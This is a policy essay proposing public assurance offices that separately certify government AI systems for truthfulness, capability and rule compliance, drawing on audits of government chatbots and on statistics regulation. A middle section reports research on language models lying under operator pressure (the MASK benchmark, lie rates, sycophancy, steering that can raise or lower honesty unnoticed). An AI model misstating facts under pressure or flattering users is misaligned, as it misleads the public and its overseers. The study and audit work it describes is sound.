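# Independent assurance offices for government AI: certifying truthfulness, capability and compliance separately

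## What an assurance office for government AI would do

An assurance office for government AI would be a public body, independent of the agencies it examines, that tests the AI systems those agencies use and publishes its findings. Government AI includes chatbots that answer the public, assistants that draft and summarise for officials, and software that scores or sorts cases before an official decides them. The office would check these systems on behalf of the people who depend on them, who can rarely do so themselves. It could test how well a system does its task, whether the system and its operator follow the rules, and whether the system is truthful, meaning it avoids false or unsupported statements. Truthfulness needs a separate test because a chatbot can be useful and follow the rules but still mislead people.

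### A confident answer to an unsettled question

In December 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) dropped its recommendation that every newborn get a hepatitis B shot. In March 2026 a federal judge paused the change, which restored the old recommendation. CIDRAP's *The State of US Vaccine Policy* (2026), a digest from an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, recorded the reversal a day later. The agency's newest fact sheets contradict the recommendation in force, which could change again because the government has appealed.

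On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot offered as the starting point for anything people need from the federal government. The site draws on about 29,000 government websites and runs on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, according to FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together*. The physician and journalist Céline Gounder sent it 37 questions and reported the results in CBS News' *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*. She asked about the newborn shot in three ways, and each time the chatbot directed her to the December 2025 fact sheets and left out the court order.

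When Gounder asked the AI how it chooses between official sources, it replied that it gives priority to the agency that runs the programme, then to the most recent official page. Gounder points out that this works as long as agencies update their pages when the science or the policy changes. The rule fails when a court has paused the policy described on the most recent page.

The chatbot handled another conflict better. CDC pages contradict each other on vaccines and autism, and its answer began by saying that the pages "currently do not all say the same thing". It quoted both versions and did not present either as the federal conclusion. It probably did better here because the autism conflict was visible on the agency's own pages, while the hepatitis B conflict was between those pages and a court order. Thirty-seven questions from one journalist can't establish how often the chatbot goes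 wrong, but they do show a kind of failure that an ordinary user has no way to notice, because the answer about the newborn hepatitis B shot read as if the matter were settled.

The cause of a second episode from the same week is less clear. On launch day the chatbot answered a question about fraud in the 2020 presidential election by citing federal assessments that had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome. A day later it answered the same question with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections." The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings, and that the chatbot continued to contradict the president about inflation. Outsiders cannot tell whether an instruction or a fault caused the change, but an examiner with access to the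 system's configuration and change log probably could.

### Which systems, and how many

America.gov is a public chatbot, the kind of government AI that most people will encounter. Staff assistants, the second kind, do similar work for public servants. Austria's Federal Chancellery has been rolling out one, GovGPT, to all public servants since July, and krone.at's *Minister Kneissl?* reported that it gave the wrong names for the chancellor, the justice minister and the interior minister. The third kind, decision support, is software that flags, ranks or summarises cases for an official who then acts on them. The FBI uses machine learning to triage threats at its field offices, and the US Department of Veterans Affairs has a tool that summarises clinical data. Citizens never see this output, but the officials who read it may rely on it heavily.

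The United States publishes a yearly inventory of AI "use cases", the applications of AI that agencies declare, whether planned, running or retired. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the inventories of 11 agencies in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). Those inventories listed 1,110 use cases in 2024, up from 571 in 2023. Uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from 32 to 282. Of the generative AI uses, 61% supported internal work and 15% fell under government services.

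That count is now out of date. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that runs the inventory, lists 3,611 use cases for 2025. Reports of the increase since 2024 differ because they use different baselines. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 1,757 use cases for 2024 and an increase of 105%. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives an increase of 69%, which implies about 2,130 use cases in 2024. The two also give different numbers of reporting agencies, 56 and 41.

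Part of the growth comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 reported use cases to 425, and FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* quotes its spokeswoman as saying that the agency had changed its reporting, not its practice. Without NASA, the government would still have added about 1,000. Many entries are also plans. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts 1,818 as deployed or piloted, about half. The figures also understate use in some ways, because the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies don't report at all and a single entry can cover many users. Eric Ueland, an OMB official, said that more than three quarters of the big agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

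Agencies labelled 445 of the 2025 use cases "high-impact", which requires measures such as testing before launch, an impact assessment, monitoring and a route of appeal. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact systems in operation lacked some of the required information about risk. The label covers only AI that serves as "the principal basis" for a decision, so it may not cover a chatbot that merely informs people, though Veterans Affairs did apply it to a call-centre voice bot. Agencies presumed another 110 systems to be high-impact, then decided they were not and gave them a separate label.

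### Assurance, audit, certification, accreditation

Assurance means that an examiner checks a system against written criteria and reports the result to the people who rely on it. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) uses the word similarly, to mean measuring, evaluating and communicating an AI system's trustworthiness.

An audit is a form of assurance with rules about evidence. The standards GAO follows require its auditors to gather enough appropriate evidence to give "a reasonable basis" for their conclusions, so auditors who lack that evidence can't offer an impression instead.

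Certification adds a public verdict to an evaluation. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, adopts a definition in which an independent body states that a system has met criteria set in advance. The office therefore has to evaluate a system before certifying it, because a certificate issued without an evaluation doesn't show that the system met the criteria.

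Accreditation is an assessment of the organisations that test, inspect or certify. In Britain, the national accreditation service, UKAS, assesses whether they can do so competently and impartially. A laboratory might be accredited to run certain tests on chatbots, but its accreditation would not show whether any particular chatbot had passed them.

It also matters who does the checking. In a first-party check, the organisation that built a system tests it. In a second-party check, a customer tests what a supplier has delivered. A third-party check comes from someone independent of both. These categories can overlap in government, because an agency can be builder, customer and operator at once. The White House's National Design Studio built America.gov and the General Services Administration runs it, so even a careful test by either would come from an interested party. The UK government observes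 that, for the public, who does the assurance matters as much as the process. An assurance office would count as a third party only if the agencies it examines could not steer it.

### Accuracy, truthfulness and honesty

A standard must define accuracy, truthfulness and honesty precisely, because people use these words loosely. Accuracy is the share of questions a system answers correctly. A truthful system avoids making false or unsupported assertions. An honest system reports what its own information supports, including how confident it is, so it can still be mistaken.

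Take an invented chatbot, the benefits assistant, which answers public questions about benefits from an agency's guidance. It can get one of these right while missing the others:

- **Accurate only.** Someone asks whether a gift from a charity counts as income. The guidance is silent, but the assistant answers "no" as a flat fact, and a tribunal later agrees. The answer scores as correct. It was still a guess in the clothing of a rule.
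- **Honest only.** The agency forgot to update a page, and the page still shows last year's savings limit. The assistant quotes the limit and names the page and its date. It has reported its information faithfully, and the limit is wrong.
- **Truthful only.** Someone asks how to appeal, which the guidance explains clearly. The assistant replies that a caseworker can help. Every word is true, a marker would score it as a miss, and the assistant has held back what its information supports.

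*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) formally defines a system as truthful if every statement it makes is true, and as honest if it believes every statement it makes. A system that never states anything meets both conditions, so a developer also has to aim for useful answers.

Evans and colleagues prefer regulating truthfulness to regulating honesty. Nobody has an agreed way to find out what an AI system believes, or whether "belief" is the right word for its internal states. A system rewarded for false statements in training could also satisfy an honesty rule by coming to believe them. But truth is hard to enforce too, since enforcers don't always know what is true. Evans and colleagues therefore propose regulating "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false where the system could feasibly have recognised this. Judging negligence means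 asking what information the system had, how well current AI can understand the topic, and what standard of evidence suits the field.

An assurance office can borrow most of this and avoid the puzzle about belief. An examiner can't read a model's beliefs but can compare its answer with the guidance it had to work from. In the hepatitis B case, the examiner would check whether the court order was among the sources that America.gov searches. If it was, the system ignored evidence available to it. If it wasn't, the fault lies more with whoever chose the sources, and the honest course would have been to warn users that the chatbot doesn't follow litigation.

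### Three questions for one system

The office can put three questions to any system, and each leads to a different product:

- *Does it state only what its evidence supports?* The answer is a truthfulness certificate, a published finding on how the system expresses uncertainty, how it handles evidence, and whether human feedback has bent its answers. (Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, and people tend to rate agreeable answers well.)
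- *Does it do the task well?* A capability audit measures this.
- *Does it obey the rules?* A compliance audit checks the system and its operator against laws, policies and contract terms.

America.gov would probably get mixed results. Gounder found that it did several tasks well. It told her to call 911 first when she asked about chest pain with a numb arm, its Spanish answers matched its English ones, and it explained Medicare enrolment windows. An answer drawn from the December fact sheets also complies with the site's rule that answers come "only from official government sources". But the same answer fails the question about evidence, because it presented a suspended policy as current.

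Examiners of capability and truthfulness can also treat the same error differently. When asked about insulin, the chatbot said that "most" plans under Medicare Part D, the drug benefit, cap the price at $35 a month. That described a voluntary pilot from 2021, and Congress extended the cap to every plan in 2022. A capability auditor would mark the answer wrong and move on. A truthfulness examiner would want to know why the chatbot described the old pilot instead of the current law, because the same fault could cause errors in answers that the test set doesn't cover.

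### What exists in late 2026

In the United States, GAO audits how agencies manage and buy AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) urged agencies to collect and apply lessons from earlier purchases. These audits examine agencies and don't establish whether a given chatbot's answers are accurate. The OMB inventory depends on what agencies choose to report about themselves. Federal purchasing policy also requires language models to be "truth-seeking", but a contract requirement is not independent evidence that a system meets it. Anyone tracing these rules will now need to look for two terms, because an executive order of 29 September tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". For now, both terms cover the same systems, as National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov*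 explains.

Britain has gone further in building a market. The UK government counts 524 companies that sell AI assurance, worth about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. To raise their quality, it considered certifying the professionals, certifying their processes or accrediting the firms. It chose to start with the professionals because it judged the market too young for the other two. Certifying AI products themselves was outside the scope of the government's roadmap. The firms also complain that they can't get enough information about the systems they assess. A public office would face the same problem, as would the licensed private verifiers that some reformers favour.

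None of these arrangements certifies a government's own AI for truthfulness. They cover only two countries, though, and another government may already have an office that does. The idea goes back at least to 2021, when Evans and colleagues proposed certification bodies to assess whether AI systems are robustly truthful and adjudication bodies to rule on challenged statements. They worried that political interests could capture such institutions and use them for propaganda or censorship. An office that checks whether the evidence supports an answer is less open to this abuse than one that rules on what is true. Some risk remains because someone still has to decide which sources take precedence, such as a court order over a CDC fact sheet.

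## What capability and compliance audits establish, and what they leave out

INTOSAI's *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (ISSAI 100, 2019) defines three types of public audit. INTOSAI is the international organisation of supreme audit institutions, the national public auditors such as GAO. In a financial audit, the auditor judges whether a body's financial information follows the reporting rules and is free from material misstatement, meaning fraud or error large enough to matter. In a performance audit, the auditor judges whether a programme or institution is economical, efficient and effective. In a compliance audit, the auditor compares what a body does with the rules that govern it, which INTOSAI calls "authorities".

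Performance and compliance audits carry over to AI fairly directly. A capability audit of a chatbot is a narrow performance audit that covers effectiveness but usually not cost. Financial audit has no established counterpart for AI, but it is the closest model for a truthfulness certificate because the auditor judges a body's statements rather than its management. A ministry that wasted half its budget can still get an unqualified opinion, which states without reservations that its accounts give "a true and fair view", as long as those accounts show where the money went.

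The parallel is loose, though. Financial audits are always what INTOSAI calls attestation engagements, in which the body measures itself and presents the result, and the auditor gathers evidence about that result. A ministry draws up one set of accounts a year, but nobody draws up an account of the thousands of new statements a busy chatbot makes each day, and each user sees only their own conversation. An examiner would therefore have to do the measuring, which INTOSAI calls a direct reporting engagement and treats as the normal form for performance audits. Accountants also work from a detailed framework that defines a correct entry, and examiners of chatbots have nothing comparable.

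Auditors can also give conclusions at two levels of assurance. With reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, the auditor states whether the subject meets the criteria. With limited assurance, the auditor checks less and says only that the procedures found nothing to suggest a failure. Readers of a report that found no problem therefore need to know which level of assurance it gives.

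### The steps of a capability audit

A capability audit starts with a specific task. "Answers questions about benefits" is too vague, because the questions could be about general rules or one person's claim, and could come from a claimant or a caseworker. The auditor has to specify who is asking and what a good answer would let that person do.

The auditor next needs a test set, a collection of questions with agreed answers. The questions should resemble what people really ask, including badly worded ones, and the developer shouldn't see the set beforehand. The auditor then needs a scoring rule that records more than whether an answer is right or wrong, since an accurate answer can still omit the deadline that the person needed.

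The auditor also has to choose the operating conditions. The clearest model is the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an office Congress created in 1983. It oversees tests of weapons in realistic combat conditions, with typical military users, and judges whether the equipment is effective and suitable for them. It also has to report whether the testing was adequate, which few AI evaluators do. For a public chatbot, realistic conditions would mean the live website, the current version and the instructions the agency has given it.

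Testing a model before purchase can't supply this last part. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, has a partnership with the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government. Such testing can help an agency choose between models, but the finished system also includes the documents it searches and the operator's instructions, and either can change the answers. Good scores for both models behind America.gov wouldn't have shown that the chatbot would miss the court order on hepatitis B shots.

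### Six questions for a tax chatbot

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada tested a government chatbot's answers directly, but only briefly, in *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), an audit mainly of telephone service. The auditors asked Charlie, the chatbot on the agency's website, six tax questions, two each on individual taxes, benefits and business taxes. Charlie answered two of the six accurately. The auditors asked other publicly available AI tools the same number of questions, and those tools got five right.

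Charlie answered two of six questions correctly, which is too small a sample to estimate its accuracy precisely. If the six were a random sample of all the questions it might receive, its true accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere between about 4% and 78% (the standard 95% interval). The range for the other tools would be about 36% to almost 100%, so the two ranges overlap. The result is a good reason to run a bigger test, but it doesn't support much more than that. The score also doesn't separate false answers from failures to answer. That distinction matters because a taxpayer who gets a useless reply is better off than one who files a wrong figure, and Charlie's replies tended to be brief, with little context.

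The same auditors made 167 calls to the agency's human agents, which is a far better sample. Agents accurately answered 17% of general questions about individual taxes, 56% of those about benefits and 54% of those about business taxes. Completeness was lower than accuracy for benefits, at 33%, and for business taxes, at 31%. These figures matter when judging Charlie because a person who gives up on the chatbot may well ring the contact centre. An auditor who compares the chatbot only with a perfect answer key, and not with the human agents, will misjudge its value.

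The audit also shows why an operator's own scores need checking. Since 2019 the agency had reported accuracy and call quality above 87%. Its evaluators had rated every business-tax call in one sample accurate and complete. When the auditors reviewed the same sample, they judged 90% of the calls accurate and only 50% complete. Accuracy and completeness counted for 9% of an agent's performance score, while call length and keeping to the schedule counted for 45%.

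A capability score also goes out of date. The version of Charlie that the auditors tested was a rule-based system that did not generate its own text, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025). In a briefing from the same month, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), the Canada Revenue Agency said that a generative chatbot would soon draw on more than 18,000 of its webpages, up from 6,000. Readers can infer almost nothing about that system from the two-out-of-six score. When a member of parliament asked whether the agency should scrap Charlie, the Auditor General, Karen Hogan, called it "a management decision", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Auditors normally report how a service performs and leave its future to the people who run it.

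American auditors found a more basic problem at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which had no performance measures for the chat services it offers to people who owe tax. The IRS's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), reports in *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) that the IRS had still expanded these services and made the live chat permanent. Its usage records were also unreliable. They showed one employee handling 603 live chats at once on a system that allows three. An attestation engagement is impossible when the operator has measured nothing that an auditor could check, so TIGTA examined the automated chatbot itself. It identified 29 responses and 44 keywords or questions where the bot either gave too little information or failed to recognise what the taxpayer had typed.

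The list of faults is useful to the people who maintain the chatbot, but it doesn't show how often a taxpayer encounters one. The chatbot gives preprogrammed responses, so someone can read and correct them one by one. A generative chatbot composes a new reply each time, so an examiner has to sample its replies and estimate how often they are wrong.

### What compliance auditors look for

Most recent audits of government AI in the United States are compliance audits based largely on documents. In September 2026 TIGTA reported on five AI systems that help the IRS select its workload, all of them in use and labeled "high-impact" by the government. Two had no documented impact assessment, as ExecutiveGov reported, and the IRS had assessed the other three under older guidance. Four of the five had no records of data-quality testing.

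The rules behind these findings come from an April 2025 OMB memorandum, which gave agencies a year to adopt safeguards for high-impact AI. The required impact assessment must cover the quality of a system's data, and an agency must safely stop using any AI that does not meet the requirements. IRS managers said that, as of July 2026, they were still waiting for Treasury instructions on implementing the memorandum. The IRS agreed to finish the missing assessments by November, seven months after the deadline.

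The inspectors could establish that the IRS was unable to demonstrate the quality of its data, but not whether the data was good. IRS staff told the inspectors that they had checked the data and found it fit for use, and FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* quotes the report as saying that managers "did not prioritize" writing down standard procedures. The four systems without records may therefore run on good data, and the one with records may not, since even a poor test can be documented in detail. The missing documentation is still serious for a system that influences whom the tax authority examines. There is also some reason to doubt the data itself, because the web page of the data warehouse that feeds all five systems warns users not to rely on its data in place of the source systems for operational decisions.

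Auditors can check only the systems they know about. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025, of which 65 were not made public because they were too sensitive or were exempt research projects. By December the inventory had reached 225. IRS policy calls for independent reviews of all high-impact uses, so the coverage of those reviews depends on which uses are labeled high-impact.

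The Small Business Administration (SBA) and its inspector general disagreed over whether an AI system was high-impact. In January 2026 the agency signed a $300,000 deal with the software company Palantir for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. It left the pilot out of its AI inventory, and its managers said the system wasn't high-impact, although it could flag a borrower's loan as fraudulent. The inspector general believed it was high-impact, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*. If the managers are right, most of the safeguards don't apply and auditors have nothing to check against the high-impact rules. The inspector general also found that the agency had no finished AI strategy, no policy on generative AI and a governance board that had not yet met. The agency accepted all six recommendations.

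A compliance audit can go deeper than this when its criteria cover the system itself. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by Dutch government bodies, against a framework that covered governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT security and ethics. Three of the nine met all the basic requirements. The problems with the other six included weak control over the algorithm's performance and risks of bias and unauthorised access. For instance, the auditors looked at whether the police had checked a crime-prediction system for bias, not just whether a policy on bias existed.

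The court's later work covered more systems in less detail. In 2024 it asked government organisations which AI systems they used, and 70 of them reported 433. The organisations had assessed the risks of fewer than half of these systems, and about 5% appeared in the public register of algorithms. A survey like this covers hundreds of systems that a close examination of nine would miss, but it relies on what each organisation reports about itself.

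### A catalogue of questions for auditors

The Dutch court also worked with the public auditors of Finland, Germany, Norway and the United Kingdom on a guide, *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, which they first published in 2020 and later updated. It includes a catalogue of risks and suggested audit questions for each stage of a system's life: how the organisation manages the project, where the data come from, how developers built and tested the model, and what happens once staff start using it. It also suggests which documents auditors should request and whom they should interview at each stage.

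The catalogue covers parts of both kinds of audit. An auditor who follows it might ask for the written reason for choosing the model, which is a compliance matter, and then rerun the model on test data, which is closer to a capability audit. The catalogue is particularly good on systems that sort or score cases. If an algorithm predicts which benefit claims contain errors, the auditor can compare its predictions with what caseworkers later found and check whether it makes more mistakes about one group than another.

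The same auditor could inspect a chatbot's data, contract and change log, but would find the last stage hard because a free-text answer has no single outcome to compare it with. The auditor must first decide which claims the answer makes, whether the guidance supports each of them, and whether the tone suits the strength of that support. A standard for truthfulness would need criteria for those decisions.

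Governments could write truthfulness into the rules and have compliance auditors enforce it, but only with criteria that different auditors would apply in the same way. Federal purchasing policy already asks for "truth-seeking" models, and INTOSAI counts agreed terms among the authorities that a compliance auditor can use. But audit criteria must also be understandable, complete, reliable and objective, and two auditors could apply "truth-seeking" to the same answer and reach opposite conclusions. If someone wrote criteria that solved this problem, a compliance audit could cover truthfulness, but the auditor would then be running a truthfulness test.

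### Two versions of the benefits assistant

The invented benefits assistant shows how far these results can diverge. Suppose its agency has to choose between two versions and runs both on the same 1,000 questions (all the numbers here are invented). The guidance settles 800 of them but not the other 200, such as whether a charity's gift counts as income.

Version A tries to answer almost everything, while Version B declines more readily, either outright or by explaining that the guidance leaves the point open. The test counts any reply to one of the 200 questions as wrong unless it declines in one of these ways. Even a lucky guess gets no credit, because the reader can't tell it from a rule.

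| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions it answered (of 800) | 800 | 740 |
| Answerable questions it got right | 720 | 700 |
| Unanswerable questions it answered (of 200) | 160 | 20 |
| All answers given | 960 | 760 |
| All wrong answers | 240 | 60 |
| **Right answers as a share of answerable questions** | **90%** | **87.5%** |
| **Wrong answers as a share of answers given** | **25%** | **7.9%** |

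A capability auditor who tests only answerable questions will correctly rank A first on those questions. A helps 20 more people but also gives 180 more wrong answers, misleading nine people for each extra person it helps. Three in four of A's answers are right, but users can't tell which ones. A compliance auditor might see no difference between the two versions. Both could have the same impact assessment and privacy review, and both could have testing records, with A's showing the higher score.

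An agency could also reasonably dislike B, because it gave no answer to 60 people whose questions the guidance does answer. Those people have to go elsewhere, and if the agency's telephone agents perform like the Canadian ones, some callers will get a wrong answer.

If each right answer earns one point, each declined question earns nothing, and each wrong answer loses *p* points, A scores 720 − 240*p* and B scores 700 − 60*p*. B is therefore the better choice when *p* is greater than one ninth, meaning that a wrong answer does more than a ninth as much harm as a right answer does good. For questions about benefits, the harm is surely greater than that. A person who is wrongly told that a gift doesn't count as income may spend money that the agency later reclaims, whereas a person whom B turns away loses some time.

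The result also depends on the mix of questions. The test set had 200 unanswerable questions in a thousand, which may be far more than the public asks. If the true figure were 50, and both versions behaved as before, about 14% of A's answers would be wrong, compared with about 6% of B's. The break-even point would rise from a ninth to a bit under a third. B would probably still be the safer choice, but the gap would be much smaller. An auditor who published the 25% without saying how the test set was composed would mislead readers.

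### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

The comparison of A and B shows that one system can be better at the task and worse at stopping when it should. It doesn't show whether a system's statements ever conflict with the answers it would give if asked plainly. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) set out to measure such conflicts directly in *The MASK Benchmark*. They argued that many tests presented as measures of honesty mostly measure knowledge, so a model with more factual knowledge appears more honest.

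Their test has 1,500 examples. Each contains a factual proposition whose truth is known, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and a "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to misstate it. For example, the model might have to write a press statement for an organisation that the facts would embarrass. The researchers record what the model asserts under pressure. They also ask the same question separately in neutral terms three times, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. If the answers are consistent, they treat the shared answer as the model's belief.

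Comparing the model's belief with the facts measures accuracy, and comparing its statement under pressure with its belief measures honesty. Ren and colleagues count a statement as a lie only when it contradicts a consistent belief, which excludes evasive replies and cases with no stable belief. Another language model classifies the responses. Its labels matched the researchers' in 86.4% of the cases they checked, so any individual score may contain some error.

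Among the ten models whose lie rates are listed together, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest at 26.6% and Grok 2 the highest at 63%. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the amount of computing power used in training, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly). For honesty the correlation was −0.60, meaning that models trained with more computing power tended to lie more often under pressure.

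That negative figure shouldn't carry too much weight. The models are now old, and they came from five families with different training methods, so the effect of size can't be separated from the effects of each company's choices. The result does show that, at least in those models, honesty doesn't automatically increase with knowledge. A government office would also need to adapt the test. Few members of the public press a benefits chatbot to write propaganda. Pressure is more likely to come from the operator, whose standing instructions might tell the chatbot to stay positive about a programme or avoid a topic. MASK also tests only for explicit falsehoods, so an assistant that withheld information about a right of appeal would pass.

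Work published in 2026 mostly supports certifying truthfulness separately from capability, though one finding counts against it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment that used the MASK method, in which about 83% of models gave way under pressure. Neither size nor general capability guaranteed honesty, and models of similar size and accuracy differed widely in how honest they were. It adds that stronger reasoning might help a model deceive more skilfully. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) argues instead that models become more likely to choose the honest option when they reason before answering. The disagreement is hard to settle from these two papers, because a model could reason its way to honesty in an ordinary dilemma and still give in to an instruction to mislead.

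*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a more telling experiment, which adjusted a model's internal activity as it wrote, without retraining it. On MASK, Llama-3.3-70B gave honest answers 53.6% of the time without steering and between 75.5% and 81.2% of the time with the three steering methods. The model had read nothing new, so the improvement can't have come from learning more facts. The gains were largest when the model was pressured to contradict a well-known fact or one supplied in the prompt, and smaller when it was pressured to make up statistics.

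A developer could therefore make a system more honest without waiting for a better model. Someone could also adjust it to be less honest with little effect on its exam results, and a capability audit would not detect the change.

### Is truthfulness only a part of capability?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that the office doesn't need a separate test, because answering well includes declining when appropriate. On this view, if version A guesses when it should decline, it is bad at the task, and the capability auditor wrote a poor test. Adding the 200 unanswerable questions and penalising wrong answers would correct the ranking.

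This is arithmetically correct. If the auditor gives a point for each correct answer and each proper refusal, A gets 760 out of 1,000 and B gets 880. Nothing about measurement requires these questions to be in a different audit. Capability and truthfulness also overlap a lot in practice, since a system that knows little can say little that is true. Ren and colleagues themselves report that scores on TruthfulQA, a well-known test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, fell as models grew and then rose in still larger ones. Waiting for better models seems to have been a decent strategy for that kind of truthfulness.

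*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) collects earlier findings on how model behavior changes with size. As models grew, calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, tended to improve. Sycophancy, the habit of shading answers to please the user, tended to get worse. Canale then measured how much further training models of different sizes need to meet a fixed standard. The formula is *B* = *aN*^α, where *B* is the further training needed, *N* is the size of the model, *a* is a constant and α shows how quickly *B* grows with *N*. If α were 1, a model ten times larger would need ten times as much further training.

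For false answers, the exponent α was −0.05, so a model ten times larger needed about a tenth less correction. For sycophancy, α was 0.89, so a model ten times larger needed nearly eight times as much. If both measured only capability, we would expect the two exponents to be closer. But the evidence is thin. It comes from a single researcher's pilot, which tested one family of open models with two-choice questions. Canale classes the sycophancy result as undetermined because it is unclear from the data whether α is below 1. The exponent for false answers also changes considerably if the target depends on how many errors each model made initially.

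The better reply to the sceptic is that a single score hides a judgement about how much wrong answers matter. To combine right answers, wrong answers and refusals, somebody has to choose *p*, the penalty for a wrong answer. An agency that wants fewer telephone calls has a reason to set it low, while a claimant who might have to repay money would set it high. Neither can tell from the combined score which value the auditor chose, and the agency can offset a rise in confident errors with a rise in coverage. If the auditor reports the three separately, the agency can still pick version A, but it has to do so openly, with the 25% reported.

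A broader capability test would also need to include pressure, conflicting sources and users who push for a particular answer, none of which appears in a normal set of questions. An auditor could add all of these, but the capability audit would then contain a truthfulness test. Whether one body should run both is a question about how to set up the office. In either case, the auditor can't assume that a high score on the ordinary test shows how a system will behave under these conditions.

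## Public bodies that already judge honesty: statistics, forecasts and intelligence

Some public bodies already judge whether people in government claim more than their evidence supports. Britain has a regulator for official statistics, and an economic forecaster that must publish an account of its forecast errors. In the United States, intelligence agencies grade their analysts' reports partly on how well the reports express uncertainty. Nobody set up these arrangements with AI in mind, but an assurance office would face the same problem of judging whether a statement is honest when nobody can yet say whether it is true.

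### Official statistics and the badge they can lose

The Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 requires the UK Statistics Authority to publish a code of practice. The Authority's regulatory arm, the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), maintains the code and assesses statistics against it. OSR released the third and current edition on 30 October 2025, according to its *Refreshing the Code of Practice for Statistics*.

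Statistics that meet the code carry a badge and the label "accredited official statistics", but are called National Statistics in the Act. In NTIA's terms, this is closer to certification than accreditation, because OSR examines the statistics themselves as well as the people who compile them.

The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025) sets ten standards under the headings of trustworthiness, quality and value. Producers must measure error, including bias, where possible and give readers estimates of error and confidence. They must also explain a figure's limits prominently and summarise in words, numbers or graphics how the uncertainty might affect its use. A margin of error in a technical annex wouldn't meet this last requirement. If unemployment seems to rise by a tenth of a point but the survey can't detect so small a change, the producer should say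 so in the release itself.

The code also requires producers to warn users before changing a method and, where possible, to recalculate earlier figures so that the series stays comparable. While they are testing a new or reworked statistic with users, they can label it "official statistics in development".

The code has no pass mark. Assessors have to judge how much error is too much, which depends on what people use the figure for. Two assessors could disagree about whether a warning is prominent enough, but that is easier to settle than whether a model is "truth-seeking", because they would be arguing about a particular warning on a particular page.

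A producer who wants its official statistics accredited asks the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) for an assessment. OSR checks the statistics against every standard in the Code of Practice for Statistics and publishes a report. It can later carry out a narrower compliance review. If the statistics have fallen well below the code's standards, OSR suspends the accreditation when it thinks the producer can fix the problem within 12 months, and cancels it otherwise. OSR's *Suspension and cancellation of accreditation* explains that its concern is greatest where users might be materially misled and trust the figures because they are accredited. Producers can ask OSR to remove the accreditation but can't remove it themselves, even when their concerns about the statistics are valid. Once accreditation is suspended or cancelled, producers must draw readers' attention to the loss, but they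 can continue to publish the figures.

OSR uses this power often. Its *OSR Publications in 2025/26* lists 23 suspensions in a year, compared with seven new or restored accreditations, eight assessments and 14 compliance reviews. Suspensions tend to come in clusters because many publications can rely on one survey. OSR's *Cancelled or suspended accreditations* records that seven sets of statistics based on the Annual Population Survey lost their accreditation on 9 October 2024.

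### Police recorded crime, 2014

The best-known withdrawal concerns police-recorded crime in England and Wales. The 43 territorial forces and the British Transport Police record the crimes, the Home Office collates the data, and the Office for National Statistics (ONS) publishes the results. The ONS had taken over publication from the Home Office only in April 2012.

The warnings began well before the withdrawal. Sir Andrew Dilnot, who chaired the UK Statistics Authority, told MPs on the Public Administration Select Committee that several earlier reports had raised concerns, one of them about the lack of regular audits of police records since 2007–08. The records could also be compared with the Crime Survey for England and Wales, which asks people about crimes they have experienced. The two had been diverging for a decade, according to Full Fact's *Police crime figures not good enough for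 National Statistics quality mark*, and ONS had suggested that the police figures might understate the number of offences.

The UK Statistics Authority had last assessed the crime statistics in April 2011. Its *Statistics on crime in England and Wales* explains that it moved them up its list for re-assessment partly because of the publicity about police recording and partly because the publisher had changed. On 15 January 2014 the Authority withdrew the National Statistics designation from the figures based on police records. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Police crime figures can't be trusted* quotes the Authority's report as finding "accumulating evidence" that the underlying data might not be reliable.

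The Authority's formal grounds were narrower. It concluded that ONS didn't know enough about the quality of the police data to assure users that the statistics met their needs or to warn them fully about the limitations. It also thought that ONS couldn't gather this information in the time normally allowed, according to the passages quoted in Police Professional's *UKSA Downgrades Police Crime Statistics*. The Authority therefore didn't have to work out how many crimes were missing. Its decision resembles an auditor's disclaimer, in which the auditor gives no opinion because there isn't enough evidence. The decision was against ONS, although the police had recorded the data and the Home Office had collated them.

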